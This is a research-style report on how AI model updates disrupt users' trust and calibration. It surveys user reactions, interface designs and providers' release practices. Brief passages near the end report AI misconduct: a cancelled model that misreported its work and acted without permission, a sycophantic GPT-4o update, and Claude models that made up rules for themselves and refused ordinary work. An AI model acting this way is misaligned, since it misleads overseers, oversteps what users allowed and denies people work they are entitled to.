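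El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports that sadness rose by 2.67 standard deviations for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT. These effects are extremely large; a rise in negative posts from 13 to 38 percent is only about 0.6 standard deviations if each post counts as one observation. The published figures probably compare daily averages, which vary much less than single posts, so they do not mean the typical user became that much sadder.

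A before-and-after comparison also has no control group. News of the Italian order may have upset Replika users whatever the update did to their companions. A forum for a similar app that did not change would help to separate the two effects. If the share of negative posts there had risen by 5 points in the same weeks, the update would account for only 20 of Replika's 25 points.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used this kind of comparison to study a different question, the effect of starting to use Replika. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers followed the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 users for a year before and a year after they first mentioned the app, and compared them with similar users. The paper reports mixed effects, including more writing about other people but also more about loneliness and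 suicidal thoughts.

De Freitas and his colleagues had no control group, but the updates are the most likely main cause of the reactions they found, because the rises were large and sudden and many of the posts were about the change itself. Expressions of anxiety, stress and grief also increased immediately after 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms, according to a 2026 preprint by Do and colleagues summarised in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). Coincidence is unlikely to explain a pattern across so many dates.

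It is less clear why the reaction to GPT-5 faded faster. Infobae notes that OpenAI had announced its update and Replika's owner had not, but we cannot tell from these two cases how much an announcement helps, because they differ in other ways too. People choose Replika for companionship and ChatGPT mostly for other things. OpenAI also gave users access to GPT-4o again within days, whereas Replika's owner restored the old behaviour only on 24 March 2023, after the 30-day window had closed.

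### Mourning and disappointment

The Harvard study also included seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and compared this with losing other things, such as a favourite app, a car or a pet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss.

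One would expect disappointment when a useful tool gets worse, so the difference suggests that Replika users were mostly reacting to something other than the quality of its output. However, the survey asked about an imagined loss, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel.

The wording of such surveys can make attachment look like trust in an AI's answers. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) asked 101 members of Replika forums to rate the statement "I can count on [condition] when things go wrong" from 1 to 100, for their Replika and for seven other relationships. A user could agree completely because the companion comforts her when she is upset, but still not expect it to give correct medical advice.

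### Errors, ways of working and lost companions

Users may post angrily about an update because the new model makes more errors, because it no longer suits the way they work, or because they have lost a companion. A count of negative posts combines these complaints. Only errors and poor fit concern trust in joint work, since a user can mourn GPT-4o while believing that GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes.

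Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, distinguished attachment to GPT-4o from dependence on it for work in posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted to demand the model's return. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded every post. They found attachment in 402 posts and dependence for work in 192, including 93 that expressed both. Of the 501 posts that expressed at least one of these, 38 percent mentioned work.

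The work category still includes complaints about both errors and poor fit. Some users said that GPT-5 was unreliable on complex tasks. Others had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their prompts and routines around them, and they lost the benefit of that work even if GPT-5 was just as accurate. One user said, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which sorted Japanese and English comments about the same update, includes a clearer complaint about errors, from a user who wrote that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Another user called its performance uneven, but was comparing its weaker results with those of competing products. Both comments could be counted as complaints about performance, but only the first suggests that the update made anything worse.

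None of these counts shows whether the users were right. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had published measurements testing #keep4o users' claims about GPT-4o's successors. Complaints about errors are fairly easy to test by running both models on the same tasks, but complaints about poor fit are harder to test because the tasks and the standard of success are the user's own. The user would have to repeat her usual work with both models and judge the results, preferably without knowing which model produced each one.

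In many posts, users objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found the language of rights in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of the others. The share was 51.6 percent among posts with strong words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these posts, 16 of which used the language of rights. Mentions of a loss of choice had no clear link to language about grief or companionship. Such objections can accompany any of the other complaints. They show distrust of the company, which does not necessarily lower a user's estimate of how often its model is right.

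The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai's percentages therefore describe the protest and do not measure how many ChatGPT users felt the same. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag for longer, using GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o both because of their relationship with it and because they found its replacement inadequate. They also complained about changes while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Someone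 who had chosen GPT-4o because she knew its weaknesses could no longer be sure she was talking to it.

Users' complaints about losing a companion depend heavily on what they believe the AI to be. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people make sense of the loss according to how human they consider the companion, whom they hold responsible and how final the loss seems. The same update can therefore leave one user grieving and only annoy another, even if it changes the answers equally for both.

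De Freitas and colleagues link companionship to trust. They suggest that a consistent persona helps users predict how the AI will react, and that this makes trust possible. A user who can no longer make these predictions has lost part of her mental model of the AI, which can matter for work as well as for companionship. But her grief alone does not show how often she expects the new AI model to be right.

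### One writer's account

*Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, a spring 2026 post on the blog The Future of Being Human, illustrates how a new model can suit a user poorly even when he isn't attached to it as a companion. The writer calls Claude "it" and does not think it is conscious. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 while writing a book because it could capture the tone he wanted. He found Opus 4.7's prose full of clichés, and the more guidance he gave it on his style, the worse the results became.

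His trust fell much more for writing in his voice than for other tasks. He calls a briefing the new model wrote competent and informed, and he does not accuse the model of getting more facts wrong. He still asked Claude to check the final draft of the post for grammatical errors. A survey question about his overall trust in Claude would not have shown this difference between tasks.

The account is good evidence of how a change can disrupt someone's work, but weak evidence of what changed or when. The writer says he began using Opus 4.5 a year earlier, although Anthropic released that model only in November 2025. He suspects that the trouble began with Opus 4.6, and wonders whether the faults that Anthropic had just reported in Claude Code were related. He also considers that he may have become more sensitive to how AI models write, in which case his standard would have changed, whether or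 not the model did.

One reader replied that they had thought Claude had got worse and that the post explained it. Other readers may be right about what they noticed, but their agreement with an explanation they have already read is not independent evidence for it.

### Surveys that follow users over time

Repeated surveys can include people who never post about an update. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at a German university, conducted over about six months with small samples of 21, 36 and 23 people. Participants reported how often they used AI, and they worked on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Those who used ChatGPT for a problem also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

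Daily use of AI rose from 11 of 21 people (52.4 percent) in the first survey to 22 of 23 (95.7 percent) in the third. Participants remained confident that their solutions were correct, but became less confident that they could prove it on the harder problems. On the hardest problem, 47.8 percent of answers were right, while confidence in the solution was 34.6 points higher. This looks like overtrust, but only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the two figures may not describe the same people. The sample of 23 is also small enough that the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 67 percent.

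People joined and left between the study's three rounds, so it is sometimes closer to three separate surveys than to a panel. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second round had not taken part in the first, and some of the rise in daily use may be due to this change in participants. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and had no comparison group, and they describe the results as exploratory. The questions about the problems referred to ChatGPT in general, so the answers cannot show how people responded to a particular update.

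The decline was in people's confidence in their ability to check, which is different from trust in ChatGPT. If the pattern holds more widely, it would make updates harder to cope with, because people who use an AI more and are less able to check it are less likely to notice new errors.

Use can also rise while trust falls. Suppose a user faces the payoffs of the box-labelling game, where handing over a task breaks even if the AI is right 80 percent of the time. She expects the AI to be right 85 percent of the time on summaries and 75 percent on translations, so she hands over only the summaries.

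After an update, her estimates fall to 70 and 65 percent. In the same month she becomes much busier, so doing a task herself becomes twice as burdensome and the threshold falls to 60 percent. She now hands both tasks to the AI. The provider's records would show her using the AI more, although she trusts it less on each task.

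## Trials of interface designs that aim at calibrated trust

Designers try to keep trust in line with reliability by changing what users see or must do before they accept an AI's answer. In most trials, the AI's reliability stayed constant, so claims about whether a design would still be effective after the AI is updated are mostly inferred from how the design works.

### Confidence scores

The simplest design displays how confident the AI is in each answer. Calibration error measures how much this stated confidence differs from the AI's accuracy. To calculate it, a developer groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

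| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

In this invented example, the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. With the payoffs of the box-labelling game, a user who believed the figures would accept the 60 answers above the 80 percent threshold and lose 60 cents. If the figures were accurate, she would accept none and lose nothing.

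Useful confidence needs a low calibration error, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The system in the example is right on 71 of the 100 answers, so if it displayed 71 percent next to every one, its calibration error would be zero. But that display wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people make good use of a model's well-calibrated confidence scores. In their first experiment, 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Their trust followed the model's confidence more closely than the other workers'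 did, even when they could not see the model's prediction before handing over a case, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

The reason may be that people and models often find the same cases hard. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of 70 high-confidence cases and 60 percent of 30 low-confidence ones, for an average of 84.5 correct out of 100. A user with perfectly calibrated trust accepts the model's answers on the 70 and decides the other 30 herself. The total stays at 84.5 if she is also right on 60 percent of those 30, and rises to 90.5 if she is right on 80 percent.

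Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from it. But the model was right 83 percent of the time without marital status and 84 percent with it, so the extra information probably helped the participants little either. The comparison between participants who saw the model's confidence and those who didn't also had only 36 people in each group, so it could have missed a small improvement.

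The confidence figures were accurate because the test cases came from the same census data as the training cases. Concept drift can make such figures wrong. Wages have risen since 1994, so suppose 90 percent of people with a certain profile earned less than $50,000 then and 65 percent do now. The model would still predict "less" with 90 percent confidence, because it calculates both the prediction and the confidence from the profile alone. At the game's payoffs, a user who accepted such predictions would lose an average of 3 cents on each. After covariate shift, confidence figures can also be wrong, because nobody has compared them with accuracy on the new kind of input.

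The experiment with coloured dots showed that users can learn to correct for misleading confidence. However, they can do this only if they find out which answers were right, and their correction goes out of date when the system next changes. It is more dependable for the developer to recalibrate the confidence figures on fresh labelled cases after every update.

Another option is to display a separate warning for unfamiliar inputs. Ventura and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier with a "reliability score" that measured how closely each image resembled the training data. In one case, the classifier gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of 11. This kind of score can reveal covariate shift, but not pure concept drift. Even with this score, participants' judgements of the AI became no better calibrated over 15 cases.

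### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

Chatbots usually give no confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text how confident the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

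The 301 participants read questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on 50 to 63 percent of them. Participants overestimated accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

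Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations in three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that part of the problem comes from how models' answers are worded rather than from users' judgement. However, the trial measured estimates of accuracy, and better estimates would help people at work only if they acted on them.

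Because answer length affects trust, an update could change trust without changing reliability. Users will probably trust a new version more if it gives longer answers, even if they are no more accurate. If a provider tells the model to be brief, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, users may trust it less even where its answers are just as good. Wording that matched the old model's confidence could also mislead users of the new one, so developers would have to match it again for each version.

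A single confidence level for a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail against no display. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the argument, and a third saw every uncertain word shaded red. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

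| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words raised agreement with the model from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, the only statistically significant change in agreement. But agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, and half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Shading therefore encouraged people to agree whether or not the model was right, and its effect on accuracy would depend on how often the model was right. With a model that was right 90 percent of the time, the same increases would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points. After an update that made the model wrong more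 often than right, they would have lowered it.

By contrast, participants who saw the diagram with scores for individual steps searched the web on 24.7 percent of questions, compared with 34.2 percent for those without a display. They also followed fewer links and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let participants judge the model's answer without outside sources. The search rates give some support for this, because participants who saw the diagram searched on 33.9 percent of the questions the model had got wrong and only 15.7 percent of those it had got right. In the group without a display, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

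Participants targeted their checking better but still did not make better decisions, perhaps because the questions were too hard for lay people. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident was right only half the time. The model generated the scores itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their scores, since real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. If an update makes the scores less accurate, users who have replaced web searches with the diagram will have lost an independent way to notice.

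### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge whether an answer makes sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested such explanations on three data sets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

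Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together. Anything that makes people accept the AI's answers more often helps then. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which the AI detected deception with 87 percent accuracy and people with 51 percent. If explanations led people to accept the AI's answer in ten more of every hundred cases, chosen at random, they would get 3.6 more right on average. The same change would bring no average gain if the person and the AI were equally accurate.

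In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested an explanation that showed how much each attribute contributed to the model's prediction. In theory, this should help users calibrate their trust, because the lack of a standout attribute could alert them that the model is uncertain. They found no perceivable effect, though they acknowledge that another design might work better.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of thinking about a task against the benefit, and most explanations do not reduce the effort. Checking a paragraph of reasons can take as long as doing the original task, so people accept the answer unchecked. The paper therefore predicts that explanations will reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easier or when the benefit of being right is large enough.

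The box-labelling game can make this precise. Suppose that a check costs *k* cents and always reveals whether the AI's answer is right. A check prevents a 16-cent loss whenever the answer is wrong, so for a user who would otherwise accept the answer it pays when

*k* < 16(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. If *p* is 90 percent, a check is worth up to 1.6 cents. A user should skip a check that costs 3 cents, but if an explanation lowers the cost to 1 cent, she should make it every time.

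Suppose an unannounced update then lowers *p* to 80 percent. A check is now worth up to 3.2 cents, but a user who still believes the old figure will skip the 3-cent check. With the better explanation, she keeps making the 1-cent check, so she catches the new errors and learns that the AI has become worse. Explanations that make checking easier should therefore remain useful after updates, because the user tests the current answer instead of relying on what she knew about the old model. Explanations that only make answers more persuasive would increase the losses from the new errors.

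### Disclosed limitations

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling users about an AI's weaknesses before they start prevents too much trust. They varied the introduction to their skin-cancer classifier. One group saw no examples. Other groups saw two predictions in which the classifier was confident, two in which it was not, or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

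Disclosing this weakness raised trust. Participants who knew about it rated their trust in individual predictions at 0.73 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 among those who saw no examples. A check confirmed that participants had noticed the disclosure. Perhaps they took openness about the weakness as a sign of quality, or felt they understood the system better after a longer introduction. It is less clear whether trust became better calibrated, because the two groups differed on only three of the six measures of AI performance that the researchers compared with trust.

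Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no detectable difference. The cases participants saw afterwards mattered more than the introduction. Villavicencio and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Metzger and colleagues, who found that disclaimers about a language model's limitations can reduce over-trust. The two results may differ because a disclaimer encourages general caution, while Ventura and colleagues described one technical weakness that participants could not connect to particular images.

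A more specific disclosure would help more at first but go out of date sooner. A doctor who reads that a model is unreliable for younger patients can check those predictions. If the next version makes its errors on elderly patients instead, the old notice leads her to check the wrong group. Each version therefore needs a new test and a new disclosure.

### Making the user decide first, or wait

Some interfaces show the AI's advice only after a delay or after the user has given her own answer. Designers call these features cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think about the advice before accepting it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which these designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations with the AI's recommendations.

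Participants were less comfortable with the designs that improved their performance, and they trusted and liked them less. A company that chooses its interface by asking users which one they like would therefore tend to reject the one that protects them best. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, when it gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

These designs also take time. If deciding first adds ten seconds to each of 200 answers a day, it takes the user more than half an hour a day. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis but not for correcting spelling. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that forced all its staff to decide first would therefore slow everyone down and might help mainly those already inclined to think for themselves.

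Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer should remain more useful after an update than a confidence score, because it does not depend on measurements of the old model. It can also help users notice the change, since they see how often the AI disagrees with them. How well this works depends on how much they know. The figures below are for yes-or-no questions and assume that the user's errors and the AI's are independent.

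| User's own accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases when the AI is 95% accurate | When the AI is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 23 |
| 70% | 32 | 38 |

An expert's disagreements with the AI would more than double, while a novice's would rise by less than a fifth, and the novice would have good reason to blame her own mistakes. If the AI and the user also tend to be wrong about the same cases, disagreement is a weaker signal for both the expert and the novice.

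### Prompts when trust and reliability diverge

Constant warnings and confidence figures add to users' work, so adaptive designs are meant to intervene only when someone seems to trust the AI too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested one with 116 people who inspected potholes with a simulated drone. The drone's automatic inspection could become more or less reliable with the weather. Software monitored how participants relied on the automatic inspection and, when their behaviour suggested too much or too little trust, displayed one of four kinds of cue to make them reconsider.

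*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* appears to describe this study and reports that the cues improved both trust and team performance. It also describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how a cue would affect the user's reliance before deciding whether to show it.

Such a system can detect misplaced trust only if it has a good estimate of the AI's current reliability. In the simulator, the weather was a clue to that reliability, but an unannounced model update may provide none. If the software still uses the old model's test results, users who accept the new errors will appear well calibrated. Worse, a user who has correctly noticed the decline will appear too distrustful, and the software will prompt her to rely on the AI more.

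Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype chatbot interface that scores the chatbot's trustworthiness and the user's trust in it, each from 0 to 1. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the interface shows a message asking the user to verify the output carefully. If trust is lower than trustworthiness by more than the threshold, the message says that the system generally performs well and that the user can rely on it.

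Fifteen people used the prototype, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks, and their sessions produced 144 recorded steps. Without their knowledge, a researcher introduced flaws into some of the chatbot's answers and lowered its score each time. At one point in a legal session, the participant's trust score was 0.88 and the chatbot's score was 0.73. After another flaw, the chatbot's score dropped to 0.49. One step later the participant's trust score also fell, to 0.65, as the designers had hoped.

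Users' trust scores stayed exactly the same after 16 of 25 such declines, even though Ding and colleagues allowed for the delay. In some of the other nine cases, the score went up. About 85 percent of the score came from whether participants accepted or rejected answers, and the rest came from their own ratings. An unchanged score may therefore mean only that a participant did not notice a flaw and accepted the answer, as she had accepted the sound one before it. The study recorded 25 declines among 15 people, which is too few to show how often users in general would miss one. Ding and colleagues present it as a test of the tool, not of its users.

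The standard warnings had little visible effect. When the prototype showed only a warning to users it classed as trusting too much, their trust scores stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Correcting the chatbot's answer appeared to work much better, narrowing the gap between the user's trust score and the chatbot's score in all six cases of apparent over-trust. But the gap narrowed because the researcher raised the chatbot's score with each correction, by design, and in three of the six cases the user's trust also rose. The narrower gap would be real progress only if the chatbot's score measured how reliable it had become.

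Another problem was the prototype's starting score, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Participants' trust started at an average of 0.66, so the program classed all 15 as too distrustful before they had seen any answers. These users may have been right to be cautious, because a general test result is weak evidence of how well a model analyses a legal dispute. The program would have intervened on 103 of the 144 steps, although it was meant to interrupt people only when necessary.

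Lower thresholds for riskier work did not help either. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest interventions, because the gaps between the scores happened to be smaller there. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should automatically collect evidence on the current task and record what changed each score. These changes would make the design much better suited to updates, but in many jobs the evidence arrives late.

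### Repairing trust after errors

Users may keep avoiding an AI that made mistakes but has since improved. Designers have tried to regain their trust with messages borrowed from research on robots and human relationships. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves tested four of these messages with 300 people in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024). Half the participants judged a simulated AI's labels for shapes, and the other half judged its labels for animals. Each participant saw ten labels when the AI was right 80 percent of the time, ten when it was right 20 percent of the time, and ten more when it was back at 80 percent.

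Before the last ten, four of the five groups each saw a different message: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the model had been updated. The fifth group saw none. The update announcement came with a six-second delay to make it more believable. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set of ten.

When the AI became less accurate, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. After accuracy recovered, announcing an update restored trust most, to above its original level. Ratings were about 0.7 points higher than with no message or a promise, and about 1 point higher than with a denial. Trust was next highest after an apology, but the difference was statistically clear only when compared with a denial. A promise did no better than no message, and a denial did worst. Some participants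 considered the denial deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves.

These differences are strikingly large, given that the AI performed identically in all five groups. They also raise the main objection to trust repair. A message that restores trust when the AI's reliability has not recovered makes calibration worse, and a provider has a commercial reason to send it. Pareek and colleagues did not test this case, since the AI's reliability recovered equally in every group.

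Their results nevertheless support part of the objection. As in the earlier example of an unannounced update, users who know that the model is new can disregard how the old one performed. If the announcement were true, they could estimate the AI's accuracy at 80 percent, the same as at the start, whereas an estimate from all 30 labels would be only 60 percent. Neither estimate justifies more trust than at the start, because the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. The extra trust looks like an effect of the message itself. It does not prove over-trust, however, because a questionnaire score does not correspond to an exact level of accuracy, and participants may have trusted the AI too little at first.

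An apology gives users no such reason to set aside old evidence. Some participants found the expression of regret persuasive, though others objected that an AI has no feelings. Any trust an apology restores is warranted only if something else has made the AI more reliable.

Users would probably discover that an announcement was false if the AI's performance really declined, but only where they can recognise its errors. Participants in the trial received no feedback, but they knew the common shapes and nearly all the common animals, and could see when the AI got those wrong. They used its performance on these familiar items to judge whether to trust it on rare animals and invented shapes, which they could not check themselves. The odds that they accepted the AI's label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. One participant regained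 trust after the apology and lost it again when the AI misidentified a cow.

This habit takes little effort and helps users monitor an AI after an update. Designers could support it by mixing in cases that users can judge for themselves. It works only if the AI's performance on familiar cases is representative of its performance on the rest. If an update leaves the easy cases intact but introduces errors on difficult ones, users would see correct answers and extend their trust to the cases where the AI had become worse. Announcing the update as an improvement would add to this misplaced trust, and the users who know least about the task would take the longest to notice the problem.

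## Release practice and regulation

Developers decide when to change an AI system, who gets the new version first and what to tell those users about it. Microsoft researchers published an early statement of good practice in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). Two of its 18 guidelines are that designers should limit disruptive changes when updating a system's behaviour and notify users when its capabilities change.

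"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" condensed more than 150 existing recommendations into a short list. Forty-nine design practitioners then looked for examples of 20 popular AI products following or breaking the guidelines. They could understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but the study did not measure whether following them improved users' decisions. The box-labelling experiment by Bansal and colleagues supports the advice to update cautiously. The evidence on notifying users of changes is mixed, because in the trial by Pareek and colleagues an announced update raised trust above its original level although the AI was no better than at the start.

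### Tests before release

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even if user ratings looked good. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, offer volunteers an early "alpha" version.

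OpenAI has since cancelled at least one release because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy, but was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is consistent with the promise, but these faults are easier to treat as safety problems than flattery is, because an agent that oversteps its permissions can do direct damage.

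New models have continued to reach users with faults in tone. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant partly to remove preachy phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath.", according to *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* in The Indian Express. But the new model habitually ended answers with irritating teasers for the next one, which OpenAI soon corrected.

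None of the remedies that OpenAI announced in 2025, or Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, mentions counting new errors case by case. In its guidance on retiring models, OpenAI instead advises customers to compare the old and new models themselves, on representative requests, before they switch. A company with a labelled test set can do this, but most chatbot users cannot.

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to keep measuring the effect of each line by removing it. Removing lines had already exposed the harmful length limit. The drop appeared in both models, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

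Removing one line at a time misses some faults. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, the other still applies when either is removed, and the score may not change. A prompt of 40 lines has 780 pairs of lines (40 × 39/2). By the earlier calculation, an auditor needs about 1,000 prompts per version to detect a three-point fall reliably. Testing every line therefore takes about 40,000 answers, and testing every pair takes about 800,000. At the 5 percent significance level, about two of 40 harmless lines would appear to matter by chance.

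Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the memory fault. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known fault and did not measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### Staged release, waiting and rollback

A staged release, in which a few users get a change first, can limit the harm from faults the developer has missed. Suppose a million people use a service, one in 1,000 affected users complains each day, and the developer notices a fault after 100 complaints. If everyone gets the faulty version at once, the developer notices after a tenth of a day. If only 1 percent get it, the developer notices after ten days. In both cases, users have by then spent a combined 100,000 days with the fault. But if restoring the old version takes another day, the full release adds a million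 days to that total and the staged release adds only 10,000.

A staged release lets the developer compare complaints from users of the old and new versions on the same day. It reveals a fault only if the developer measures something the fault affects. OpenAI had tried the sycophantic model on a small group of users, but they liked it. Anthropic missed the three faults of 2025 even though it was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups.

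In April 2026 Anthropic promised that it would release any change that might make Claude less capable gradually, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it goes further. Like a small release, a soak period can miss faults. Weeks of testing had not caught the length limit, and testers who never left a session idle could have gone months without seeing the memory fault.

Rollback has the strongest evidence of these measures, since it ended the GPT-4o incident and several of Anthropic's. It also suits users who had learned where the old version makes mistakes, because that knowledge applies again. It cannot help when the world has changed and the model has not, since the old version is then wrong too.

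Restoring an earlier version may not restore trust. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated Anthropic's April 2026 report but doubted that the company had fixed everything. The user had found Claude Code barely usable in the preceding days. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people also remained cautious long after the AI had returned to normal.

### Monitoring and user reports

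In September 2025 Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such tests can catch faults that never occur on a test server. When 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers, about one in 125 test prompts sent through the public service would have reached a wrong server. By recording which server gave each answer, engineers could then have compared the servers directly.

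Seven months later, Anthropic's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting, but the company immediately confirmed that the software running its models was working properly. That software had caused the 2025 faults, so the new monitoring may have helped to rule it out this time, though Anthropic does not say that it did.

Anthropic says that users made it possible to find and fix the faults by sending feedback from inside the program or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. It had promised in 2025 to develop better tools for investigating such reports while preserving users' privacy. User reports seem to be the best-supported way to find faults that the developer did not think to test for, but they arrive only after the harm has begun and depend on users recognising that something is wrong.

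Later events suggest that the remedies have not ensured that users are told about changes. Around 27 October 2026, users discovered two new sentences in Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5.5 instructing it not to recreate existing video games. An Anthropic employee confirmed the change on 30 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games*. Anthropic had promised to test such changes but had not promised to announce each one beforehand, and it has published nothing that shows whether it tested this one.

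The complaints about wrongful refusals are hard to judge. One developer, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients, said Claude Code began refusing the work only after someone asked it whether the new rule applied. He first said the work was licensed, then acknowledged that the games' publishers had not authorised it.

The "overcaution" that users reported in November 2026 also reached the public versions. Anthropic found it in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Infobae reports that, until a fix is ready, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review the rules it has set for itself and drop those it no longer needs. This workaround helps only users who know about the problem.

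OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates has had at least one visible result. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* reports that OpenAI publicly described its correction to GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers and gave examples of the phrases it was reducing. A notice like this is useful because users can check it against the answers they get.

### Snapshots and change logs

Companies that build software on a language model can usually pin it to a fixed version of the model, called a snapshot, and so decide when to switch to a new one. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes an assurance that OpenAI will not make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. Outside auditors can test this promise, but the evidence for the one claimed violation discussed earlier was weak.

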